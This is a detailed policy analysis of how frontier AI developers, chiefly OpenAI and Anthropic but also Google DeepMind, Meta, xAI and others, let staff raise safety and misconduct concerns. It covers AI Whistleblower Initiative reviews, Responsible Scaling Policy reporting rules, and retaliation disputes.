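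Under the policy's country appendix, staff in Ireland can report additional kinds of wrongdoing, including gross mismanagement, danger to health or safety, and attempts to conceal either. Other entries reduce reporters' privacy. In South Korea, OpenAI may need to confirm the identity of people who report harassment, and in the United Arab Emirates it may have to disclose a reporter's identity to the authorities during an official investigation.

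### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's assessment

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy, sent its findings to the company's leadership and discussed them with the company. On 27 January 2026, fifteen days after OpenAI released the revised policy, AIWI published that review with a preliminary look at the revision. AIWI assessed the 2024 policy against Transparency International's principles and the EU directive, and compared OpenAI's claims with the practices companies had reported to the Future of Life Institute.

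The reviewers know whistleblowing well. Wim Vandekerckhove, a professor of business ethics, is the convenor for the ISO 37002 standard. Jennifer Gibson co-founded Psst.org, which supports whistleblowers in the technology industry, and Sonya Smallets is an employment lawyer in San Francisco. Ashley Gjøvik faced retaliation at Apple after raising concerns internally. Kosmas Zittel and Detlev Böttcher work for Whistleblower-Netzwerk, the German organisation that hosts AIWI. Most of them work on the whistleblower's side, and AIWI presents none of them as a specialist in testing AI models, so their review is a better guide to whether the procedure is fair than to whether it could resolve a technical dispute.

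AIWI found seven priority issues in the 2024 text that were likely to deter well-informed insiders. The 2026 revision dealt with some of them.

| Problem in the 2024 text | What the 2026 text does about it |
|---|---|
| Legal controls the process, although its duty is to the company | Compliance now coordinates, but its independence is unclear |
| No independent governance or oversight | Some reports may reach a board committee, but nobody has a stated duty to oversee the system |
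| No monitoring of the system and no public figures | Nothing |
| No commitment to keep reporters informed | Deadlines for misconduct reports |
| Unclear whether the protections are legally enforceable | Nothing |
| Confusing scope and recipients | A separate category and review for AI Safety Concerns |
| No documented rules for protecting confidentiality | A consent rule, for EU staff only |

AIWI made 13 recommendations and judged that the revision had "significantly or partially" addressed eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical: a stronger role for Compliance, a separate category for safety, and promises to keep reporters informed. The count is a little generous. AIWI itself describes the progress on the first two as partial. It also treats the new deadlines as part of the whole policy, but OpenAI placed them in the misconduct procedure, so there are no deadlines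 for handling a researcher's AI Safety Concern.

The first remaining gap is independence. OpenAI does not explain who Compliance reports to or whether Legal, HR or an executive could overrule it. AIWI also could not tell whether the subject-matter experts who help review safety concerns come from inside the company. If they do, they may work with the people whose decisions they are judging.

The policy has no appeal process. An employee who thinks Compliance misunderstood a concern cannot ask anyone else inside the company to review it again, or take it directly to the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI warns that not every safety concern "may be resolved to the employee's complete satisfaction". That is honest, since experts do disagree, but their disagreement is also a reason to have a second person review the concern. A short appeal to one board member who has technical advice would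 be enough for most cases.

Enforceability matters more than either of these to someone deciding whether to risk a job. A company's policy does not by itself create rights that an employee can enforce in court, and most OpenAI staff work at will. AIWI points out that OpenAI neither makes its promise against retaliation binding nor tells staff that it may be voluntary. OpenAI has also not ruled out using attorney-client privilege, which keeps a client's discussions with its lawyers secret, so an employee who sued for retaliation might be unable to see what the company's lawyers and managers had said about the report.

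Finally, the policy does not commit OpenAI to counting reports, measuring how long they take, or telling the board, staff or the public about their outcomes. Without this information, an employee cannot know how many safety concerns the Integrity Line has handled or whether any of them changed a launch. AIWI also lists several duties under SB 53 that the policy leaves out, such as monthly updates to the person who made the report.

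AIWI judged only the policy's text and accepts that OpenAI may do some of these things in practice without writing them down, but a frightened employee has only the written policy to go by. AIWI calls the policy the most comprehensive among frontier developers, but it had little to compare it with. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published no comparable policy, and Anthropic had published one only on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

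It is also hard to know how much AIWI influenced the revision. OpenAI told the group that it was already reworking the policy when the findings arrived. SB 53, which the new text refers to by name, took effect in the same month as that text and gave the company another reason to revise. AIWI reports OpenAI's statement and does not claim credit for the changes.

Even after the improvements, AIWI advises insiders to consult an independent lawyer before they report anything serious. One reason is the Supreme Court's decision in Digital Realty, which held that the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation does not protect people who report inside the company but not to the SEC. Another is research by Kohn and colleagues, which found that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. The legal point is strong, but the statistic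 is weaker evidence that internal reporting is riskier, because most people report internally first and would make up most of the cases even if both routes were equally dangerous.

### Confidentiality rules and the firings of 2026

The policy invites staff to report misconduct, but it also lists as misconduct several things a worried employee might do. These include disclosing information to third parties without authorisation, using communication channels that OpenAI has not approved, and taking documents out of its IT system unless the law protects this. Any company with valuable secrets would have such rules, but they leave few safe options for someone who wants to keep evidence of a concern or get a second opinion on it.

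In a statement in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired in autumn 2026 of breaking rules like these. The three believe they dealt with outsiders only as part of their jobs. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been a point of contact for an independent evaluator investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Another, Mikita Balesni, says he was told OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

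The Raising Concerns Policy does not settle who is right. Its right to report outside the company would not have covered the three employees' chats with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which is not a public authority. Its ban on retaliation would have protected them if OpenAI had fired them for concerns they raised internally, which OpenAI denies. Staff whose jobs include working with outside evaluators would benefit from a rule on what they may share, but the policy has none.

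House Democrats have since asked for a broader commitment. In the letter that Constantin describes, they asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They gave the company until 13 November to answer.

The firings also changed the tone of AIWI's criticism. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an October article by AIWI co-leader Karl Koch with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (Koch, 2026), accuses OpenAI of policing its own safety staff but not its own behaviour. It also complains that OpenAI repeated its accusation against the three researchers without providing further evidence. In January, AIWI had praised OpenAI's policy as the best in the field. Both judgements can be correct, since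 AIWI was assessing a document and Koch was writing about the company's conduct.

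## Anthropic's policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's public policy is narrower than OpenAI's because it covers only reports of noncompliance with the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the executive who oversees the RSP, also receives these reports by default.

### From a promise to a hotline

Anthropic (2023) first promised a "non-compliance reporting policy" in two sentences of its original RSP, released in September 2023. The policy would allow anonymous feedback and establish "an appropriate reporting chain". It had no fixed deadline and was due "as part of reaching ASL-3", the third of the company's AI Safety Levels, which are loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was at ASL-2.

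The first RSP already contained promises that someone could break at ASL-2, such as testing for dangerous abilities every three months. There was still some reason to wait for a more dangerous model before creating the channel, because a broken promise could then do more harm. Until the channel existed, the main check on these promises was the RSO, who had to report each quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the RSP. Each report had to name any deficiencies in how Anthropic was carrying out the policy.

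In 2024, Anthropic opened the channel for staff to report anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. This was earlier than it had promised, since all its models were still at ASL-2 in March 2025. The company announced the channel publicly but did not publish the text of the policy.

The announcement started an argument on a public forum about whether the policy's text mattered. One commenter welcomed anonymous reporting but wanted details, because a company could make the same announcement while running a weak or fake system. An Anthropic employee replied that a published document matters little compared with whether the company upholds the policy and staff see it as a real option, and said that both were true at Anthropic. The employee added that reviewing the policy for publication would take time and that a hostile reader might seize on a misreading. The commenter largely accepted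 that secrecy is poor evidence of a bad policy, since companies get too little credit for publishing good ones, and suggested that an outside auditor could read the policy and publish an opinion. Another participant thought the risk of publishing was trivial, because at worst a few people would say unkind things about a decent policy.

The employee was right that a document cannot prove that a channel works, but it can show who reads a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer. A careful employee would want to know that before writing one. The employee also saw no obvious reason for a government to act on a breach of voluntary commitments. If that is right, someone who found a breach in 2024 had few places to report it besides the internal channel, so the details of that channel mattered more.

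Asked on another occasion how the anonymous line worked, an Anthropic employee said that in reality they would just post an RSP concern in a suitable Slack channel. It is healthy that some staff evidently feel free to complain in front of colleagues, but this is little guide to what a new hire who does not feel free would do. Because staff can raise concerns this way, a count of hotline reports would miss many of them.

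By March 2025, Anthropic had made the rules for its reporting channel firmer. In version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it promised to protect people who report breaches from retaliation, investigate every suspected breach, and correct and document the ones it confirmed. It also promised a way to report the Responsible Scaling Officer's conduct to one or more board members.

### The policy of December 2025

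Anthropic published the policy in December 2025, the second frontier developer to do so, after OpenAI. An employee who suspected a breach could report it through a tool run by Navex, an outside hotline company, and Anthropic said it could not identify people who used the tool anonymously. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), then Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports about the RSO's behaviour went to the President instead.

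Employees who are nervous about writing to a colleague can report through an outside hotline run by Navex. Navex only passes the report on to Anthropic, which decides what to do with it, so the hotline does not make the investigation independent.

The route to the President was weaker than it looked because the President, Daniela Amodei, also helped run the company and had founded it with Kaplan and others, so an employee's complaint about one founder would have gone to another. The policy technically met the RSP's promise of access to a board member, since Amodei sat on the board.

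If the engineer with the outdated biological-weapons tests had worked at Anthropic that month, the report would have reached someone who understood at once why further training might make the old results worthless. But Kaplan's duties as RSO included approving releases, so he might already have accepted those results. Kaplan would handle a report that described the problem as a flaw in the tests, while the President would handle one that described it as a bad decision by Kaplan. Many employees would choose the milder description without realising that their wording determined who would investigate.

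The engineer would also have needed a rule to cite. The 2025 RSP set fixed triggers for retesting a model, including six months of accumulated fine-tuning. A looser RSP leaves fewer such rules, and the current one lacks the unconditional pledge to pause without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, traces that pledge to the original framework.

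It was not entirely clear who could use the channel. Anthropic wrote the policy for employees and board members, but AIWI read it as apparently also covering research partners and the outside organisations that test Anthropic's models. Including them would be useful, because an outside tester may be the first to notice that a published result differs from the one they gave Anthropic. For other outsiders, Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* lists a form for reporting security flaws, a reward programme for people who find weaknesses in its safety filters, and an email address for users. These are suitable for reporting product faults but poorly suited to reporting that the company may have broken a promise.

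Anthropic also stated that the law protects people from retaliation for raising RSP concerns inside the company. AIWI wanted to know which law Anthropic meant. Without such a law, the statement may be no easier to enforce than OpenAI's promise.

Anthropic promised to check compliance with its reporting policy through continuing monitoring and internal and external reviews, which AIWI called a first for a frontier AI company. AIWI also noted that Anthropic had not explained what it would measure or who would conduct the reviews.

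Karl Koch of AIWI told Transformer that he particularly welcomed Anthropic's decision to publish the policy because neither regulators nor a scandal had forced it. OpenAI, by contrast, published its policy after the row over its exit agreements. Koch's assessment is still a little generous, since campaigners had been asking companies to publish their policies since July, and California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, was about to take effect. Koch also wanted to see whether Anthropic would publish figures on how often staff use the reporting channel and what comes of their reports.

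### What changed in February 2026

Anthropic soon replaced the published version, releasing a new one to staff in February 2026, the month it rewrote the RSP, and to the public on 24 March (Anthropic, 2026). For several weeks, the public version was out of date. Anthropic promises to publish changes to the RSP by the day they take effect, but it has made no similar promise for the reporting policy.

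Employees can now ask informally whether something might breach the RSP without the question counting as a report. This is probably both the largest change for most staff and the smallest in legal terms. A researcher who finds a clause unclear may just want to know what it means, and should not have to file a formal complaint to find out. Informal questions may also reveal problems while they are still easy to fix.

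Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to investigate, document the findings and tell the board only when it receives a report. If a researcher asks whether a shortcut is allowed and a colleague says yes, the matter can end there with no record for the board to see. The promise against retaliation also refers to "reporters", which may not include someone who has only asked a question. Anthropic could fix much of this by keeping a log of questions and treating a repeated question as a report.

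Staff can also report by email, which makes it easy to attach evidence and answer follow-up questions. But an email from a work account identifies the sender, so the report is confidential at best, and anyone who wants to stay anonymous still needs to use the hotline.

The revision also lets reporters choose which senior leader receives the report. The RSP requires the options to include the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. The engineer no longer has to accuse Kaplan, or whoever holds the post, to have someone else receive the report. This is an improvement, though the chosen executive may be a close colleague of the RSO and may want the same model to launch on time.

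An Integrity and Compliance team now triages the reports. Its staff should be better than a chief scientist at spotting conflicts of interest and protecting a reporter's identity, and less likely to take a complaint about a test as criticism of their own work. They are probably worse at judging the test itself, so the arrangement works best if the team decides who should investigate and leaves the technical question to someone qualified. Otherwise, someone who has never run an evaluation might close a report because the breach looks minor to them.

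Anthropic also tests the hotline periodically. A line that few people use can stop working for months before anyone notices, and the first person to find out might be an employee with an urgent warning. The tests make December's vague promise of monitoring somewhat more concrete. They check whether a message arrives, which is much easier than checking whether anyone handles it well.

Anthropic has updated the RSP four times since the rewrite, most recently with version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. The changelog records no change to the reporting rules in these updates, but a July amendment affects who can spot a breach. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, which set out the dangers of its models and why it believes the benefits justify them. It used to promise the unredacted text to all staff with regular clearance. Since July it has had to give that text to at least 200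 employees, while the rest see a version with minimal redactions.

Anthropic explains that some details are too sensitive to share with everyone in a growing company, which is reasonable. But it also relies on readers of the full Risk Report as a safeguard. The company must commission an outside review if a report covers a sufficiently powerful model and the public version leaves out so much that an outside researcher could not judge its conclusions. The RSP notes that employees who have read the unredacted report can raise concerns if they think the public version omits that much. There may now be fewer people who can do this with confidence, because it requires having seen both versions.

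### What the board and the public hear

The rules on telling the board and the public have changed more than the rules on who receives a report.

| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.1 (March 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient of a noncompliance report | "An appropriate reporting chain" | The RSO | The RSO, or another executive who does not report to the RSO |
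| Reports about the RSO | No rule | A route to one or more board members | At least one recipient must be a board member |
| Regular news for the board | Quarterly report from the RSO on implementation, including deficiencies | Regular updates on substantial cases and overall trends | Quarterly updates on all reports, confirmed or not |
| Urgent news for the board | Early updates on substantial failures | Prompt notice of noncompliance that poses material risk | Prompt notice of substantiated reports that involve a material safety risk |
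| News for the public about reports | No rule | Periodic information on internal reports | Possible notice of substantiated reports that involve a material safety risk |

The best part of the current rules is that the board gets quarterly updates on every report. Under version 2.1, the RSO told the board about "substantial" cases, so someone had to decide which cases qualified. A board that hears about every report can notice when several people have complained about the same team, even if the investigator dismissed each complaint. It can also ask why a report has been open since the last meeting.

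Anthropic must promptly notify its board if it concludes that a report is substantiated, meaning that its investigation has confirmed the breach, and that it involves a material safety risk. In such cases, the company "may" also tell the public. The RSP does not define a material safety risk, so the people handling the report have to judge whether the board must be notified promptly.

Requiring confirmation first protects the accused and spares directors many false alarms, but it could delay notice of a dangerous launch until after the release. If the engineer reports the old tests a week before release and the investigation takes a month, the board would receive the prompt notice three weeks after the public got the model. The quarterly update might come sooner, or nearly three months after the report. A sensible RSO would call a director in the meantime, but the clause doesn't require it.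 A better rule would require notice when a credible report alleges a serious danger, without waiting for the investigation to finish.

Public notice is weaker still, because Anthropic keeps full discretion over it even after confirming that a breach occurred and was dangerous. A notice could expose a security weakness or reveal who complained, which is a good reason not to promise automatic publication and to delay or redact notices in particular cases. But these risks do not explain why Anthropic could not promise to disclose at least the fact of a confirmed, dangerous breach once it has fixed the problem.

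The current governance rules also omit Anthropic's promise, in version 2.1 of the RSP, to periodically release information on internal reports of possible noncompliance. That information would have covered even minor or mistaken reports, and would have let outsiders see whether staff use the channel. AIWI points out that Anthropic had already shared some information about usage informally, in a review of the RSP with the outside evaluator METR. The possible public notice in version 3.4 is not a substitute, because a long period without notices could mean that there were no serious breaches, that nobody reported them, or that Anthropic chose not to mention them.

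The Long-Term Benefit Trust is also guaranteed somewhat less information on this subject than before. Under the first RSP, the RSO's quarterly list of deficiencies went to both the trust and the board. Anthropic still has to brief the trust regularly about its Risk Reports, and the trust can now request an outside review of them. But the quarterly updates on noncompliance reports go to the board, and the RSP does not require anyone to share them with the trust. This omission is hard to understand, because the trust is a more natural recipient of complaints about senior management than executives who sit on the board.

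### The RSO's double role

The RSO proposes changes to the RSP, approves decisions to develop or release models, and reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. The RSO also oversees how the company carries out the RSP, makes judgement calls about what it means, and receives and addresses reports that someone has broken it. The RSO and the chief executive together give final approval to the Risk Reports.

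Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a report goes to a board member if it "concerns the conduct of the RSO" (the Responsible Scaling Officer), but the policy does not explain how closely the RSO must be involved. Almost any serious noncompliance report will concern something the RSO approved or was supposed to prevent. Yet an engineer might complain about a launch without mentioning the RSO or knowing who signed the approval. The exception would cover most of the reports that matter if the triage team applied it whenever the RSO had approved the disputed decision, but very few if the team applied it only to personal accusations.

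Even then, the rule requires only that "at least one recipient" sit on the board. That person need not be independent, so an executive director would qualify, and other executives could receive the report at the same time.

The power to interpret the RSP may be a bigger problem than the power to investigate. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found a small number of shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced some of its tasks for testing models' ability to act on their own, although the RSP could be read as requiring a policy update first. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. In one subject area, it had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin the RSP called for.

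Anthropic judged that none of this posed more than minimal risk, and its explanations are plausible. The three extra days, for instance, gave its teams time to improve the tests. Still, two of the four cases depended partly on unclear wording, and the company responded to the late tests by extending the interval from three months to six. It did not say whether any employee had reported the problems. An employee who had would have been relying on the RSO to interpret an ambiguous clause against the company, and the RSO could also propose a new clause allowing the same conduct. The board has to approve any such change, which limits that risk, but it does not have to approve each interpretation.

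There are good reasons to have the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) handle reports of breaches, despite concerns about conflicts of interest. The RSO is one of the few people who can tell a harmless gap in a test from one that hides a dangerous ability. The RSO also approves launches, whereas a compliance lawyer who found a flaw the day before a launch would have to persuade someone else to stop it. If most breaches resemble tests that ran three days late, convening outside investigators for each one would be wasteful.

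This argument holds for honest mistakes that the RSO did not know about, but not when the RSO knew of the problem and went ahead, because the person with the technical knowledge is then the one whose conduct is most in question. Anthropic could keep most of the benefit by separating fact-finding from fixing the problem, which it now combines. The Integrity and Compliance team could lead the fact-finding with a technical expert who had no part in the decision, and the RSO could then be responsible for fixing what they found. The choice of recipient introduced in February partly addresses the conflict of interest, but it relies on the reporter to notice the conflict and avoid it.

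### No deadlines, no appeal and an unpublished policy

Anthropic promises to investigate "promptly" but sets no deadline for acknowledging a report, finishing an investigation or replying to the person who made the report. As with AI Safety Concerns at OpenAI, a researcher can raise a problem without knowing when to expect an answer. A single time limit for investigations would not suit every case, because it might take an hour to establish that a Risk Report was late and months to establish that someone had misled an outside reviewer. But Anthropic could still set a deadline for acknowledging reports, since that requires no investigation.

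An employee who thinks the investigator got it wrong has no formal appeal. They could perhaps raise the concern again with another senior leader, but nobody has to reopen the case. They can speak publicly, since Anthropic repeats in the RSP its promise not to use non-disparagement terms against safety concerns. However, their duty of confidentiality may stop them from showing their evidence.

Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance with the RSP about once a year. The review covers procedure, not substance, so the reviewer could usefully check whether the company investigated and documented each report, but would not catch a wrong conclusion that was properly documented.

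A broader Safety and Compliance policy, which Anthropic has not published, covers other misconduct and breaches of the law. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* page also names a Whistleblowing and Anti-retaliation Policy, which may be the same document under another title. AIWI found it confusing how the published policy relates to the private ones and said it would need to clarify this before judging the system in depth.

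One argument for publishing only the RSP reporting policy is that Anthropic makes its safety promises to the public, so the public has more interest in how it handles reports of broken promises than in how it handles other internal complaints. But the two kinds of report can be hard to separate. If the triage team decides that an engineer's complaint is not about the RSP, the complaint may be handled under the private policy, and outsiders cannot tell whether the engineer would then have a different investigator, weaker protection or a better chance of an answer.

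Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 was an opportunity to publish more, since listed companies must also accept complaints about their accounting. But its public RSP page, updated on 2 December, still listed version 3.4 as the current RSP and linked to the reporting policy from February (Anthropic, 2026).

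## Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others without a full public policy

Seven of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 *AI Safety Index* had published no dedicated concern-raising policy by 3 June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence. Most of the seven address the subject publicly, usually in a page or two of a general code of conduct. Several have also described their internal rules in the institute's survey, mostly by ticking boxes. Outsiders can read those answers but not the rules themselves.

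OpenAI's policy is public, so comparing it with the company's survey answer helps show how far to trust the survey. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked whether each company's policy protects staff who go to regulators, accredited journalists or civil society groups when internal channels fail. OpenAI ticked the broadest option, then added a note that its policy protects disclosures to government agencies. The policy makes no promise of its own about disclosures to journalists, but without the note, readers of the survey would have concluded that OpenAI staff could safely make them.

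### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is part of Google, so Google's code of conduct, last updated in January 2024, applies to its staff. They can take a concern to a manager, human resources, the Ethics & Business Integrity team or a helpline, and they can report lawbreaking to a government agency. Google prohibits retaliation against any worker who reports a possible breach of the code, its policies or the law.

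Complaints about the most senior executives can also go to the Audit Committee of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The code gives only a postal address for this. A letter written at home leaves no trace on a company laptop, so this may be the most anonymous channel any of these companies offers, but the committee cannot reply to an anonymous letter. The helpline allows some follow-up, though Alphabet warns that it cannot contact anonymous reporters, who have to check back themselves in case the investigators have questions.

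The code sets no deadlines for handling reports and contains nothing specific to AI safety. If the engineer with the outdated biological-weapons tests worked at Google DeepMind, they could use the helpline to report a breach of the code or "any other Google policy", but they would have to guess whether the company's Frontier Safety Framework counts as such a policy.

Google's survey answers from late 2025 describe a much fuller system.

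| | Google's survey answers | Public code and helpline page |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Lawbreaking, breaches of the safety framework, safety concerns that may break no policy, pressure to suppress concerns, misleading claims about AI capabilities | Breaches of the code, other Google policies or the law |
| Deadlines | Acknowledgement within 7 days, updates within 30, final outcome within 90 | None |
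| If Google misses a deadline | The reporter may escalate inside the company and to regulators or other outside parties | Nothing |
| Expertise | AI experts within the whistleblowing function, and a budget to hire outside ones without management approval | Nothing |
| External disclosure | Protected under every condition the institute listed | Reports of lawbreaking to a government agency |

If these answers are accurate, Google has some of the best rules in the industry, with firmer deadlines than OpenAI or Anthropic. The Right to Warn letter left open how to decide that an internal process has failed. Under Google's right to escalate, the process would count as having failed on a fixed day, and the reporter could then go to a regulator.

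But Google's answers are hard to reconcile. It also told the institute that its agreements with staff contain clauses limiting public disclosure, and its code of conduct forbids staff to reveal confidential information to the press. An employee who called a journalist on day 91 would be relying on Google's answer to a questionnaire. An internal policy may well contain an exception that resolves the conflict. Current staff can presumably check, but former employees, whom Google says it also protects, probably cannot.

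Google disputes that it lacks a public policy. In its survey answer, it linked to the code and added that "several internal policies" also cover whistleblowing. The institute still recorded Google DeepMind as having no public-facing policy, which seems right, because any deadlines and escalation rights must be in the internal documents. In 2026 Google replied that nothing had changed and skipped the whistleblowing questions. The institute gave it no credit that year for the seven-day acknowledgement it had claimed.

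An AI engineer of Palestinian heritage at Google DeepMind has alleged in a British employment tribunal claim that the company unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military AI work for Israel. Google disputes his account and denies firing him for his opinions. In another British case, a judge rejected a sales employee's claim that Google had retaliated against her for reporting a manager. The engineer's case is more relevant to AI safety because he objected to a business decision, and a code that covers breaches of rules offers little to employees who raise such objections.

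### Meta

Meta's current code of conduct (2026) lets staff report to a manager, the legal or compliance team, internal audit or SpeakUp, a reporting system that allows anonymity "in many cases". The exceptions are covered in the Whistleblower and Complaint Policy, which Meta does not publish. Meta, then called Facebook, described this policy as "publicly available" in an undated statement quoted on the website WikiRate, but the Future of Life Institute could not retrieve the policy. Meta does publish its internal harassment policy in full.

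Meta's code protects people who raise a concern in good faith, who say they intend to, or who help a colleague do so. Staff may also give documents about a possible legal violation to a government agency without telling Meta. However, good faith does not excuse a leak. Meta treats every leak "extremely seriously" whatever the motive, and its confidentiality rules make exceptions only for contact with government agencies and for discussing pay and working conditions.

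In 2026 Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a further protocol for AI. Staff would use it to report breaches of Meta's safety framework, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, and any "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The second category follows the wording of California's SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Meta gave no date for finishing the protocol.

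The policy Meta is drafting would let staff report confidentially or anonymously. Every report would eventually reach an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer, and the Director of Alignment and Risk. These recipients should be able to recognise a faulty test and do something about it. But the Chief AI Officer may well have wanted the launch that an engineer is complaining about, and Meta described no separate route for complaints about the recipients. Meta could still let staff choose who receives a report, as Anthropic does, before it finishes drafting.

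### Meta's dispute with Sarah Wynn-Williams

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, wrote *Careless People*, a memoir of her time there. Meta took her to arbitration, claiming she had broken a non-disparagement agreement she signed when she left. An emergency arbitration ruling now prohibits her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, and she faces a fine of $50,000 for each breach. Her lawyer says he is also prohibited from promoting the book.

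She sued in federal court in California in June 2026, accusing Meta of trying to silence her (Miller, 2026, *Ex-Meta executive sues over attempt to silence her ‘Careless People’ memoir*). Law360's *Facebook's Ex-Policy Director Sues Meta Over Gag Order* describes her argument that Meta violated her First Amendment rights by using an arbitrator to stop her disclosing illegal working conditions and corporate misconduct. This is hard to argue because the First Amendment normally restrains governments, not companies.

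Meta argues that Wynn-Williams agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she accepted a $780,000 payout. She asked the judge to throw out the arbitrator's preliminary decision, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. Meta has a better argument than OpenAI had in its dispute over vested equity, because Wynn-Williams appears to have received money in return for her promises.

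Still, the arbitration is about whether she broke her agreement, so Meta can win without responding to the book's claims. A researcher who leaves Meta's AI teams with a similar agreement now knows that the company will enforce it. Anthropic has promised to exempt people who raise safety concerns from such agreements, but the institute found no similar promise from Meta. The US National Labor Relations Board had already ruled that some of Meta's confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses were illegally broad.

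Another dispute relates more directly to the code's promises. In July 2026, lawyers for two user-experience researchers, Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Meta had dismissed them for giving Congress evidence about risks to children. Both men had first raised their concerns with managers. According to the lawyers, the men met opposition and were told to avoid research that might expose Meta to liability. They went to Congress under pseudonyms in May 2025. Meta gave DeFriez notice in January 2026, citing a reorganisation, and dismissed Sevedge that May. The lawyers say each was the only member of his team to lose his job at the time.

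These allegations come from one side. Grassley (2026) put them to Meta in a letter and invited it to say if it disagreed. He also complained that Meta had still not fully answered his April 2025 questions about Wynn-Williams. If the lawyers are right, the men raised their concerns internally, then through an official channel, and still lost their jobs. Meta's code may not have helped them either, because it permits contact with a "government agency", and a Senate committee is not obviously one. OpenAI's policy avoids this doubt by naming Congress.

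### xAI

xAI's public commitment is a single statement that its employees have whistleblower protections when they tell government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety". An engineer who finds a flawed test months before anyone could misuse the model would struggle to call the threat imminent.

The company's answers to the Future of Life Institute (2025) survey in July 2025 differ sharply from those it gave a few months later.

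| | July 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for keeping the policy private | "Only applies to xAI employees" | None given |
| Department in charge | Human resources | Compliance or legal |
| Management approval before an investigation | Required | Not required |
| Anonymous reports | Not accepted | Accepted, with no technical protection specified |
| Scope | Lawbreaking, safety concerns that may break no policy, pressure to suppress concerns, misleading claims about AI capabilities | Lawbreaking |
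| Deadlines | None | None |
| Forms of retaliation named | Five, including dismissal and blacklisting | None |

Anonymous reporting and independent investigations are improvements, but the narrower scope is a serious loss. In July the engineer's worry about the tests could have qualified as a safety concern even if nobody had broken a rule, but by the end of the year only lawbreaking counted. Neither set of answers included breaches of xAI's own safety framework. Outsiders cannot tell whether xAI rewrote its policy in those months or a different employee filled in the form.

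xAI told the institute that it accepted no anonymous reports. That same month, insiders anonymously leaked documents to Business Insider about "Project Skippy", in which xAI asked more than 200 employees to record videos of their faces and conversations to train its Grok model. Some employees worried about consent forms that gave the company perpetual rights to the recordings. The leakers may never have considered complaining internally, but xAI had no way for them to do so anonymously.

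SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. A new owner can change which code of conduct applies to staff, who reads their reports and which board is told about them. xAI did not answer the 2026 survey, and the institute recorded no new policy for its staff after the sale. The institute therefore assessed xAI on its answers from late 2025, which may be out of date.

### Mistral and the Chinese developers

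The French developer Mistral says it has a "formalized whistleblower policy", which it does not publish, and an anonymous channel for users to report problems or suspected fraud. It is unclear whether staff can use that channel. But Mistral's employees depend less on company promises than their American counterparts do, because the EU's Whistleblowing Directive already covers many of the reports they might make.

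The code of ethics of Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, refers to whistleblower rules that the company may update from time to time. Employees should report breaches of the law, the code or company policy to a compliance officer, and the code prohibits retaliation. In 2021 an employee publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault and said the company had ignored her internal complaints. Alibaba fired the manager. It later fired her too, for "spreading false information", along with ten colleagues who had publicised the case internally. The case is five years old and did not involve AI, but it is the only detailed public evidence of how the company has treated someone who spoke up.

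The institute found no public policy at DeepSeek or Z.ai. Z.ai took part in the surveys but declined to answer the questions on whistleblowing, and DeepSeek did not respond. There is no public record of whistleblowing cases, retaliation or leaks at either company. This could mean that staff are content, that they are afraid to speak, or that nobody has reported on any incidents.

### Reasons for keeping policies private

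In its late-2025 evidence, the Future of Life Institute noted that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not explained why they keep these documents private. A Google DeepMind spokesperson responded to that edition of the institute's index by promising, in general terms, to keep innovating on safety and governance. xAI replied "Legacy media lies", which The Star's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025) described as apparently automated.

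xAI's explanation from July 2025, that the policy applies only to its employees, is true of most workplace rules and did not stop OpenAI from publishing its own. It also overlooks people outside the company who have good reason to read the policy. An applicant may want to see it before accepting a job. A lawyer advising a worried employee needs it too, and if it is private, the employee has to hand over an internal document to get that advice.

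Meta gave a better answer in 2026. Its policy is available to all "Meta Personnel", and the code of conduct summarises it for everyone else. Most of the people who might use the policy can therefore read it in full. But the code defines personnel as officers, employees and contingent workers, which excludes former workers. The summary also omits much of what someone nervous about reporting would look for, such as when anonymity is unavailable and how long an investigation should take.

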